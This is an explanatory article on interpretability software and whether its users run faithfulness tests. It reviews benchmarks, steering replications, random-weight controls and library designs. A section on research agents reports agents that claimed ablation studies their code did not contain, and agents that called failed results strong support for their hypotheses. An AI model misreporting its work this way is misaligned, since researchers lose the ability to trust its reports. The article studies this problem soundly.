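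The check matters because the graph is exact only under certain assumptions. Hanna and colleagues calculate its arrows while holding the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so the graph may not show why a head attended to one word and not another. It also contains error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and when these account for much of the effect, important parts of the mechanism may be missing. An intervention can show that a prediction from the graph is wrong, but the user still has to work out which omission caused the error.

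The package also depends on older code. In the version the paper describes, the default model class is built on HookedTransformer, whose end-to-end tests had been switched off in TransformerLens by June 2026. The package can use nnsight instead.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues address the problem of hidden choices with a benchmark that fixes those choices for every method. Its four tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations, and the measure for circuits is always a difference between two logits. Two methods therefore can't get different scores just because their inventors ablated differently.

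The benchmark tests methods for finding circuits rather than one finished circuit. It applies the normalised score to circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the results with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the score curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a score of 1, and lower is better.

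Suppose a method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size because they left out the components that work against the right answer. The method's CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. A method whose circuits scored 0.8 at every size would have the same CMD but a CPR of 0.8. CPR suits someone looking for the components that help with a task, while CMD suits someone who wants the whole mechanism, including the components that work against the right answer. Earlier papers often used "faithfulness" for both.

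These measures also involve a choice about how to weight circuits of different sizes. The area is calculated over the proportion of edges, so circuits with at least half of the edges cover half of the range, while those with 0.1% to 1% cover less than a hundredth. Many researchers want small circuits that a person can understand, and a method could be excellent at finding these but gain little on either measure. Looking at the scores for each circuit size avoids this problem.

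A second track tests claims about where a model represents a variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The user submits a location in the model and a way to extract the variable from the activation at that location. The benchmark then checks whether swapping the variable's value changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Methods trained for this purpose did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. That second result would have been hard to establish if each group had used its own test.

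The purpose of this package is evaluation, so every submission to its two public leaderboards must be evaluated. The benchmark runs each one on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. For the John and Mary task, that set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

Some combinations of task and model are uninformative. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the John and Mary prompts right but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in searching it for a circuit that answers those questions correctly. Mueller and colleagues also accept that the choice of counterfactual prompts and measure partly defines the task.

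## Whether users run the tests

Packages such as AutoCircuit and circuit-tracer include functions for testing an explanation, but users have to call them themselves. If users often skip these tests, the library may not be the reason, since people also skip tests when they have a deadline or when nobody asks for them. Most untested explanations might also have passed.

Evidence on how often users skip faithfulness tests is patchy, though evidence on what happens when somebody runs demanding tests is better. There is almost no evidence on whether libraries cause users to skip tests, and no published study seems to have compared researchers who had a packaged test with researchers who did not.

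### How often papers report a test

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, come closest to a count for mechanistic interpretability. They argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and they examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section stating its assumptions. Five treated a validation measure, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats.

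This complaint about how researchers interpret their tests implies that they often run them. But Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and several of the ten introduced the methods they use. People who invent a method have more reason to test it than people who install it later. Lin and Liu also had 30 papers coded from their abstracts, which can't show what experiments the papers contain.

Their coding of studies can be harsh. For example, they record no falsifiability test for the study of the John and Mary circuit, although its researchers searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported finding such sets.

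In a much larger count, from genomics, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to classify 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods to biological data. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one method. Nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successful examples and didn't say how many others they had examined. One member of the team checked the classifications for 100 papers and agreed with 98% of them.

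None of these figures measures how often researchers test faithfulness, and genomics researchers mostly use tools other than the libraries discussed so far. Still, the figures show that a field can widely adopt interpretability methods without adopting a common standard for checking them.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the kind of test they wanted to see, applying five methods to three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each method ranks the positions in a DNA sequence by importance, so the researchers masked positions in that order and measured how fast the prediction fell. For two of the five proteins, masking the top-ranked positions barely changed one model's predictions, whichever method had ranked them. Both proteins bind in regions rich in particular DNA letters, so the model may have been responding to the overall mix of letters, which no short list of positions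 can capture.

Reviews of explainable AI more broadly also find many untested explanations. *Position* (2026), which proposes a checklist for explainability papers, cites a 2023 review in which one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers included a human evaluation. That figure comes from a keyword search, which would miss any study that used other words. Of the 237 papers the search found, 54% included a human evaluation. Even an explanation that people find easy to understand can be wrong about the model.

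### Three steering methods on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on new models. Steering means changing a model's activations or using them to change its answers. One of the methods builds on the logit lens and two build on activation patching. The original studies used only a handful of models, whereas this one used up to 36, from 14 families.

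DoLa, the method based on the logit lens, is designed to make answers more factual. It favours words whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one, on the assumption that factual knowledge affects the prediction mainly in later layers. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Australia. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.4 at both layers, while "Canberra" rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The model alone would answer "Sydney". DoLa divides the final probability by the early one, which gives 1 for "Sydney" and 3 for "Canberra", so the answer becomes "Canberra".

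The original study reported a large improvement for Llama 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On one measure, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the study had calculated this measure by adding up raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. With the correct calculation, the score rose only to 0.52. Of the nine other models they tested, only Pythia 6.9B improved substantially on this measure, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

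One possible reason, seen with the logit lens, is that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers of the models examined and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the right answer.

The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given "hot, cold" and "big, small", a model can usually continue "fast" with "slow". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. Adding it to the residual stream should make the model give opposites without examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them.

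Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation. They compared the results with the accuracy each model reached after seeing five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that passed each threshold:

| Threshold, relative to accuracy with five examples | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings found | Task vector |
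|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The difference between the two function-vector columns matters to anyone packaging the method. The defaults come from the original study, where performance in GPT-J levelled off after about ten heads. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector helped it name capitals, and it kept improving up to 512, half its heads. A user who tried only the defaults would often have concluded that the method didn't work, even though other settings worked on the same model.

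The scores in the best-settings column are inflated, however. For a model with 32 layers, the search covered about 2,000 combinations of layer, number of heads and strength, and scored each on only 50 word pairs, so some of the winning combinations will have come out on top by chance.

These results don't overturn the findings about the original models. DoLa still helped Llama 7B, though less than reported. But the results contradict the assumption that other models work the same way. Library users depend on that assumption more than a method's inventors do, because a library lets them apply the method to thousands of models the inventors never tried.

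### Networks that have learned nothing

Running an interpretability method on a network with random weights is a simple way to test whether the method's output depends on anything the network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known by applying it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. If a map looks much the same after somebody randomizes the weights, it can't be showing what the classifier learned.

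In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored the features with a common automated procedure, in which a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

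In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The procedure was still detecting something, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. A random network, by contrast, turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe, such as one for "the".

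Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoders may well have found learned features in the trained models, but a high description score was not evidence of this.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, supports this reading. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders from the trained model did significantly better than those from a randomly initialised one on most measures that use labelled data, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. On one measure, the random model's autoencoders even scored higher. *SAEBench* warns against taking that result at face value, because the classifiers started from much lower accuracy on the random model.

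A control can also strengthen a claim. In GPT-2 and a smaller related model, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the effect of ablating chosen heads with the effects of ablating heads from 1,000 random draws. Ablating the chosen heads had the larger effect, with a p-value of 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

Other explanations pass one part of a test and fail another. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examines a claim that a language model writing verse chooses its rhyming word before it starts the line. On smaller open models, steering produced a curve with the same shape as the original, but no probe detected the planned word at the line break, where the original study had located it. The paper therefore distinguishes reproducing the curve from reproducing the circuit. The open models may be too small to plan this way. The original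 study also did not report steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so anyone repeating it had to guess settings that could affect the outcome.

### Agents that use the libraries

People who want an interpretability result often no longer write the code themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *you and your research agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. An AI agent that calls a library is also a user, and its behaviour is easier to study than a person's because it leaves a full record of what it ran.

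Agents often learn to use a library from a skill, an instruction file written for them. Orchestra Research publishes one for TransformerLens. The skill's section on circuits has working code for measuring a logit difference and attributing it to attention heads, and it ends with a checklist whose last item is "Validate with ablation experiments". The skill gives no code for that step, although it has a complete example of activation patching that an agent could adapt.

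The section on induction heads needs a validation step but has none. Its code feeds the model three tokens, A, B and A, and looks for heads in which the last token attends to B. An induction head would do this because B followed the first A. But B is also the token just before the last one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score just as highly. A sequence such as A, B, C, A would distinguish the two, since the induction head should still attend to B while the other head attends to C.

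One registry that distributes the TransformerLens skill adds advice on its web page to validate discoveries "with ablations and multiple prompts". That advice isn't in the file that agents load, so a second registry's copy of the skill lacks it.

Even so, this skill does more than most. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write skills, found that 33% of the skills had instructions for checking the finished output and 50% had instructions for handling errors.

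An agent can also finish a task without opening the relevant skill. It first sees only a name and a short description, and decides from those whether to load the rest. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, have designed a study of 20,400 trials to measure how often agents make the right choice. In their example, a task needs four skills and an agent has a 60% chance of loading each one independently, so it would load all four only about 13% of the time. The study concerns software engineering and measures whether agents open a skill, but an agent that opens one may still skip the last item on its checklist.

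Research agents sometimes report tests they didn't run. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. These are case studies, so they don't show how often this happens.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covers 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. The other ten were repositories written by people. An AI evaluator read each report, reran the code and filled in a checklist, and a human expert checked the same work independently.

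More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. However, an item passed only if it passed in all three of the evaluator's runs, and some failures were as minor as a missing software package. Two narrower results are more relevant to testing. The code didn't match the plan in 23% of the projects, and the conclusion lacked sufficient justification in 23%.

In two of the agents' projects, the agent ran a test and then drew a conclusion that the result didn't support. A packaged test would not have solved this problem. One agent was replicating the John and Mary circuit, which kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study. The agent's version kept −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Another agent looked for a circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Ablating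 its circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the agent still described the circuit as important.

Both agents ran a suitable test, got a bad result and still drew the conclusion they had expected. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents may remember published findings from their training data. If so, replications of famous results are a poor guide to how agents treat evidence on new questions. However, the agent studying unanswerable questions had no known answer to remember.

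Human researchers' repositories had problems too. One paper reported probing experiments and attacks on its method, but its repository had no code for either. The researchers may have run them, but nobody else can rerun them from the published code.

Developers can take the decision away from the agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a baseline system that runs every available tool, including patching with ten randomly chosen comparison prompts, before a language model interprets the results. The patching always happens, but random prompts may be badly suited to the question, and the model can still misinterpret the results.

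Access to more readouts may not help agents either. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which agents read a transcript of a model's behaviour and predicted whether a proposed change would alter that behaviour. Some agents could also inspect the model's activations up to five times with one of three interpretability tools. They predicted no better than agents with only the transcript, although each tool had helped in earlier exercises with specially fine-tuned models. The readouts may still have been true, since an agent could fail to make use of a true one. The test shows the value of comparing users with and without a tool, and nobody seems to have made that comparison for packaged tests.

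### Is the library to blame?

The closest evidence comes from Mechanist, a system for AI agents (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It has a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with code, an evaluation procedure and notes on common ways it fails. The researchers took claims from 16 recent papers and asked Mechanist, the general coding agent Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist to test the claims without seeing the papers.

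Three human experts scored the results in four areas. One was experimental design, including whether the system had intervened on the model to support causal claims and whether it had used proper controls. Mechanist scored 83.3% on design, and its scores across the four areas were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's. In one steering experiment, Mechanist used held-out data to choose the intervention strength, while Claude Code picked a fixed value without a systematic search.

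Packaging a method with its evaluation procedure may have improved testing, but the difference could also come from Mechanist's separate agent that checks results, another agent that sends weak experiments back for revision, or its database of 13,000 studies. Running Mechanist with and without the evaluation procedures in its library would be much more informative.

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using packaged interpretability tools. Zhou and colleagues cite that study to argue that people notice explanations that match their expectations and dismiss the ones that don't. A researcher who does this may see no need for a test once the first plot looks right. However, Kaur and colleagues did not compare tools with faithfulness tests to tools without them, so their study is only indirect evidence about whether users run the tests.

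Users would probably leave tests unrun even if the software were ideal. Checking takes time, and reviewers have little of it. The human experts in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on repositories written by people. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. If reviewers rarely rerun code or ask for a missing control, a researcher close to a deadline has little to gain by adding one. Some controls also require much more compute. Comparing a sparse autoencoder with one trained on a random network roughly doubles the compute needed, because it means training a second autoencoder.

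Libraries may make tests more common. Once a researcher has a working hook, ablating 1,000 random sets of heads takes little more than a loop. Heap and colleagues based their random-weight experiments on code that other groups had published for training and scoring autoencoders. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) revisits a study that used TransformerLens and extends it to the larger Llama 3.1 8B. A shared interface makes this sort of work easier.

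Shared software can also limit which models researchers study. Da Silva and colleagues left the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 model families out of their task-vector experiments because caching and tokenization varied between versions of Hugging Face's library.

The rate of testing could fall even if no researcher became less careful, because libraries also change who does the research. Suppose specialists publish 20 papers a year and test their explanations in 16 of them. A library then makes the method easy to use, and the field publishes 200 papers a year, 80 of them with tests. The share has dropped from 80% to 40%, but five times as many papers include a test, and the original specialists may be testing as carefully as before.

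A randomised experiment could separate these effects by giving researchers one of three versions of a library to study the same models. The first would contain only the method, the second would add a documented test, and the third would run that test by default. The models should have known circuits, like those in InterpBench, and in some models the obvious readout should point to the wrong component. The organisers would record who ran a test, whether it suited the claim and whether the final conclusion was correct. Checking the conclusion is essential because users can run a test and ignore the result, as the agents above did.

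Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of users who run the tests would take roughly 90 participants per version, and it would be hard to recruit that many interpretability researchers. Agents could do the same tasks thousands of times at modest cost, though the results might not apply to people.

Evidence from public code would be easier to collect but weaker. Somebody could count how many public projects written since nnsight turned off its execution check by default call `scan()`, which restores the check. Some would be calling it only to look up shapes, but the count would still put an upper limit on how many users turn a check back on after a library turns it off.

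## Library designs that keep tests with methods

Nobody has measured whether packaged tests change what researchers do, but library developers still have to decide when to run them. A library can run a test when a user loads a model, fits a lens or calls a method, and return the outcome along with the result. Developers can also run tests before a release. The choice affects which mistakes a test can catch and whether users or developers have to wait for it.

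### Loading a model or a lens

nnterp's load-time tests check names and shapes on the user's own machine. A package that distributes fitted lenses also has to make sure that each lens belongs to the model the user has loaded. The tuned-lens package's unembedding hash serves this purpose. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* documents the function that computes it, which is cheap to run because it reads a single matrix that is already in memory.

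The stored hashes have been less reliable than the function. In *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, levmckinney removed the broken ones, leaving hashes in only six of 28 lenses. Eight of the others have neither a hash nor a model revision, so a program can check the model's name and dimensions but not whether its weights have changed since the lens was trained. Two of the six remaining hashes, for LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, are identical even though the models' unembedding matrices differ, so at least one is probably wrong. If so, a strict loader would reject the right model.

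Recording the model's revision avoids some of this trouble, because the revision stays the same whatever precision the user loads the weights in. For each of five models, solarkyle lists the revision the lens was fitted to. This takes one line of text per lens, but it can't detect changes that users make to their own copy of a model.

### Fitting a lens

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes so much compute that testing it afterwards would add little. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the method, found that fitting time on GPT-2 Medium grew in proportion to the number of passages, their length and the width of the residual stream. That model's stream has 1,024 dimensions, so fitting on 100 passages takes 102,400 backward passes, while a test would take a few hundred forward passes.

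Some checks follow from the definition of the lens. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compared the fast derivative calculation with a brute-force one and confirmed that the lens matrix at the target layer was exactly the identity, as it must be because the derivative of a vector with respect to itself is the identity.

This identity check can catch one of the author's four mistakes. If the code records a layer's activation on the way into a block but the target on the way out, the matrix at the target layer is no longer the identity. The check can't catch the wrong target, token positions or averaging method, because the matrix at the target layer is still the identity. The published lens that exposed those errors came with a record of how it was fitted, so the author could use the same number of passages from the same kind of text.

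Settings vary a good deal between lenses. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* and *prabodha-lenses* both give theirs in detail, as does Festyve for a small DeepSeek model:

| Lens | Passages | Source text | Other recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | 25 | pile-10k | Target is the second-to-last layer; first 4 positions skipped |
| Festyve, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 40 | WikiText-103 | First 16 positions skipped; final change of about 0.05 |
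| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | 1,000 | FineWeb | Target is the last layer; first 16 positions skipped |
| *prabodha-lenses* | 16 | WikiText-2 | Target is the last layer; random seed 42 |

The "final change" in Festyve's entry measures how much the average matrix was still changing when fitting stopped. A small value means that fitting on more text would probably not change the lens much. But a lens fitted to the wrong layer also converges, so a small value doesn't show that the lens is correct.

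Where these details are kept also matters, because a description on a web page can easily get separated from the file it describes. Another collection, *jspace-lenses*, stores the settings inside the lens file, and *prabodha-lenses* has a machine-readable list. A library could use such records to warn users before they compare two lenses with different targets. By contrast, the text on the *jacobian lens* folder's page names the library that produced the lenses but gives no settings.

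Fitting details are not a test of the lens. They let somebody else repeat the fit or make a fair comparison.

### Returning an error estimate with the result

Captum, the attribution library for PyTorch, can return a check together with an explanation. One of its methods, integrated gradients, divides a model's output among the inputs. The user picks a baseline x′, such as an entirely black image, and the method adds up the gradient of the output F along a straight line from the baseline to the real input x. The attribution of input i is

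Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In theory, the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, and the convergence delta is the resulting error:

convergence delta = Σᵢ Aᵢ − [F(x) − F(x′)]

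Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the real input is (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 6, and the correct attributions are 3 and 3. If the code evaluated the gradient only at the real input, it would get attributions of 6 and 6, which sum to 12. The delta would be 12 − 6 = 6, so the user would know the approximation had failed.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* lists the option `return_convergence_delta` as False by default, and Captum's source code computes the delta only if the user changes this. Convenience is a likelier reason than computing time, because the function returns a pair of values instead of one when the option is on. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason because, according to Captum's code, the delta needs only two extra forward passes without gradients, whereas the method itself uses 50 gradient steps by default. If a backward pass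 takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the delta adds between 1% and 2% to the computing time.

Captum's getting-started example turns the option on and prints two deltas smaller than 0.000001. People who copy the example get this check, but it is off by default.

Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, always computes the delta and returns it in one object with the attributions, the baseline, the chosen output and the model's predictions (*Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*). Anyone who later opens a saved explanation can see how large the error was and which baseline it depended on.

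A delta of zero shows only that the attributions add up to the right total. In the multiplication example, attributions of 1 and 5 would also add up to 6. The delta can't detect a badly chosen baseline either. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* describes a model that classifies photos as day or night. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even though the model probably uses dark pixels to recognise night. Alibi would report a tiny delta for this misleading explanation.

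Users also need to know what to do with the convergence delta. In the PyTorch forum thread *Integrated Gradients - Convergence Delta as quality measure?*, a user asked what a high delta means in practice and whether to throw out samples that have one. For integrated gradients, it is sensible to first rerun those samples with more integration steps. Throwing them out could leave only the inputs on which the model behaves smoothly.

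### Warning the user during a call

The tangermeme library, which is for models that read DNA, computes convergence deltas on every call to its version of the DeepLIFT/SHAP method and warns the user if they are too high. The check reuses outputs that the method has already computed, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

DeepLIFT/SHAP replaces the ordinary gradient at each non-linear layer with a different rule, and the library uses a list to identify those layers. If a custom non-linear layer isn't on the list, the library treats it as linear and gives wrong attributions. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates this on a model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. The deltas ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 when the custom layer was missing from the list, and fell below 0.000001 after the user added it.

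The wrong attributions looked believable. For a sequence containing only a weak version of the protein's binding pattern, they highlighted the pattern, which a biologist could easily have mistaken for strong binding. After the correction, the highlight disappeared, which matched the model's prediction of little or no binding there. Captum produced the same wrong attributions and gave no warning.

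Turning on Captum's delta would not have been enough in this case. Models of DNA need a correction to the raw attributions, and Captum computes the delta after applying it. The corrected attributions no longer add up to the expected total, so Captum gave deltas between −3.8 and −2.3 even when its attributions were right. tangermeme computes the delta before the correction. A developer who adds such a check therefore has to run it before any step that changes the sum, or users will learn to ignore it.

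The threshold also has to allow for rounding error. On a GPU, rounding alone produced deltas of up to about 0.0001, hundreds of times larger than on a CPU. An unlisted layer usually causes deltas above 0.01, so a single threshold can separate the two.

SHAP, a widely used package that divides a prediction among its input features, goes further and stops with an error if the values don't add up to the model's output. This check, `check_additivity`, is on by default for tree-based models, according to SHAP's documentation. Seldon's guide to the method adds that it applies only when the explainer works with the model's raw output. In one failure from 2021, the values added up to about 25.7 trillion for a model output of about 106,000.

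The error message also includes instructions for switching the check off, and other software does this for the user. EconML, a library for estimating causal effects, calls SHAP with the check disabled. When SHAP renamed a class, EconML's code no longer matched the new name, so the check came back on. In April 2024, jcreinhold (2024) proposed a fix that would disable it again. This may be reasonable, because the check can fail over differences that don't matter. But people who use SHAP through EconML have no obvious way to know that the default has changed.

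### Interpreto's metrics and comparison tables

Some libraries provide tests as separate functions. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for attribution and concept-based explanations of language models. It has ten attribution methods and two metrics for testing their faithfulness, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked words first and measures how quickly the prediction falls. Insertion starts from an empty text and adds the highest-ranked words back. Both change the input and rerun the model, so they test whether the ranking matters to the prediction.

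The concept part of Interpreto uses nnsight to collect activations, then learns and labels recurring patterns in them. Some of its seven metrics measure how well the learned concepts reconstruct the activations, how few are active at once and whether the same ones reappear when the user repeats the training. Another, ConSim, measures how much the explanations help somebody predict the model's answers. Poché and colleagues call the reconstruction metrics measures of faithfulness, which is a looser sense of the word than one that requires intervening on the model. A set of concepts can reconstruct an activation well even if the model doesn't use most of them.

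Poché and colleagues compare concept libraries in one table and attribution libraries in another. In the first, nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens share a row with a cross under "Metrics", while SAELens, SAEBench and several other packages get a tick. In the second, Captum and Ferret get a tick for faithfulness metrics, and SHAP and Inseq get a cross.

These tables compare Interpreto with its competitors, using columns that Interpreto's own researchers chose, and Interpreto has no crosses in either. The cross for nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens is accurate because those libraries don't learn concepts, so there is nothing for a concept metric to measure. Readers could easily mistake it for a sign that the libraries lost a test they once had. The table doesn't cover the kind of checks that nnterp runs at load time. SHAP checks by default that its explanations of tree-based models add up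 correctly, but it still gets a cross because explanations can add up correctly without being faithful.

Captum includes two metrics for testing its attribution methods, both described in its *Attribution Algorithms*. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict how the model's output changes when the input changes, and sensitivity measures how much the explanation shifts after a small change to the input.

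When a metric is a separate function, users decide whether to run it. The attribution examples in the Interpreto paper load a model, compute an explanation and plot it, but don't call either metric. Adding one would take a few more lines of code and, for deletion, one run of the model for each step that removes words.

### Testing before release

Developers can do some testing so that users don't have to. Poché and colleagues have automated tests for all of Interpreto's functions, try the library on more than 15 model architectures, and check its explanations on small hand-built models. If a developer builds a model that responds only to the word "good", an attribution method should give that word all the credit. These tests catch mistakes in the code before anyone installs it, but they don't show whether the method faithfully explains a large trained model, whose mechanism nobody knows.

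People who publish lenses can do the same. The page for *olmo-3-7b-jlens* went up before any of the lenses. The plan is to upload lenses only after they pass a known-answer test against the existing fitting method, and to include the fitting settings, the convergence data and a validation report. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies pairs of lenses of two types, fitted with the same target, skipped positions, number of passages and text, so differences in those settings can't cause the two lenses in a pair to disagree.

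A more drastic option is to train a model that is easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. Every logit is an exact sum of contributions from that layer, so users don't need to check whether the decomposition adds up. The model's training also includes inputs with missing words, so users can remove a word to test its importance without choosing a baseline or putting it in an unfamiliar state.

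The burden falls on whoever trains the model. The concept layer takes up about 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the exact sum covers only the last step, and it is as hard as before to explain how the network below decides which concepts are active. The approach also doesn't help explain the thousands of existing models that people study with TransformerLens and nnsight.

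### A lens call that reports whether anyone tested it

None of these packages returns a lens readout together with a causal test of it. The design below illustrates how one could. Most of the parts already exist. The *Jacobian Lens Playground* shows the readout and the swap of two words side by side, and *JLence* has an ablation with a random control.

Suppose a researcher has 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. For each question, the researcher supplies the intermediate word ("spider"), a replacement ("ant") and the answer that the replacement implies ("6"). The call then does the following:

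1. Run the model normally, and save its answer and the words that the lens shows at each layer.
2. Run it again with the two words' lens directions swapped in a chosen band of layers, and record the size of the change at each layer and token.
3. Run it three more times with changes of the same size in random directions.
4. Return the readout, the answers from all five runs, and a record of the layers, the random seed, the lens and the model's revision.

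If d is the change that the swap makes to an activation h, and r is a random direction of length 1, the two interventions are

h(swap) = h + d

h(control) = h + ‖d‖ r

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Matching the size is important, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb the answer.

The readout, swap and controls together take 100 × (1 + 1 + 3) = 500 forward passes, compared with 100 for the readout alone. This assumes one-word answers, since longer ones need a pass for every token. Testing 20 layers separately takes 100 + 20 × 400 = 8,100 passes, because each layer needs its own swap and controls.

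If a researcher supplies only the prompts, the library returns the readout using the usual amount of compute and shows "untested" where the test results would go. It should also put this label on any chart it draws and in any file it saves, since those are what other people will see.

The researcher should decide before the run what would count against the readout. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers. Each figure is a number of questions out of 100, and the last column of numbers averages the three controls.

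| Swap gives the predicted answer | Swap gives some other new answer | Control changes the answer | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 4 | The readout passes: the direction affects the answer in the predicted way |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | The result counts against the readout |
| 5 | 65 | 62 | The change is too disruptive to tell |

In the second case, the lens shows "spider", but changing it has no more effect than a random change. The same thing happened when Claude continued a Spanish passage and the lens showed "Spanish". The researcher therefore shouldn't cite the readout as evidence that the model used the concept on these questions, though the model might still use it in some form that the lens direction misses.

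The controls are informative only over many questions, because on a single question a useless direction would have a larger effect than all three random ones a quarter of the time by chance. Random directions are also a fairly easy control to beat, since in a space with thousands of dimensions most of them probably miss whatever the model uses. Swapping two unrelated words would be a harder control, but it would take another 100 passes.

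Even with the first outcome, the swap may have replaced the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues needed a separate comparison of timing to argue against that possibility. The library should therefore record the test the researcher ran, such as "swap tested at layers 20 to 30", rather than label the result "faithful".

### The case for light exploratory libraries

Nanda built TransformerLens to keep the gap between an idea and its result small, and compulsory tests would widen that gap. In its demonstration notebook, he wrote that research should "feel like play".

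In the notebook's own example, patching the residual stream at every layer and every token of the sentence about John and Mary takes 204 runs (12 layers times 17 tokens). The results show the relevant information staying at the name of the person who gives the milk until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token. Three random controls for each run would bring the total to 816, and most of the extra runs would test places where patching has no effect. It makes more sense to sweep first without controls, then run them at the few places that stand out.

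Much exploratory work also never needs a causal test. Poché and colleagues describe a user investigating why an emotion-recognition model makes mistakes. The highlighted words look reasonable, but the concept explanations suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness. The user then finds that two data sources number the emotions differently. An untested explanation was good enough here because the user could check the suspicion against the data.

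This is a good argument against making interventions compulsory. It is a much weaker argument against checks such as the convergence delta, which adds 1% or 2% to the running time, or the tangermeme version, which adds almost nothing. Any library with an equivalent check, such as the sum check for direct logit attribution, could run it by default. The argument also doesn't apply to the "untested" label, which needs no extra runs.

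Explicit opt-outs help with the remaining cases, but when one package calls another and switches off a check, as EconML does with SHAP, the user may never find out. Opt-outs are much safer when the result records them. For example, SHAP could return a note with its values saying that their sum was not checked, and EconML could pass that note on to the user.

### Different tests for different claims

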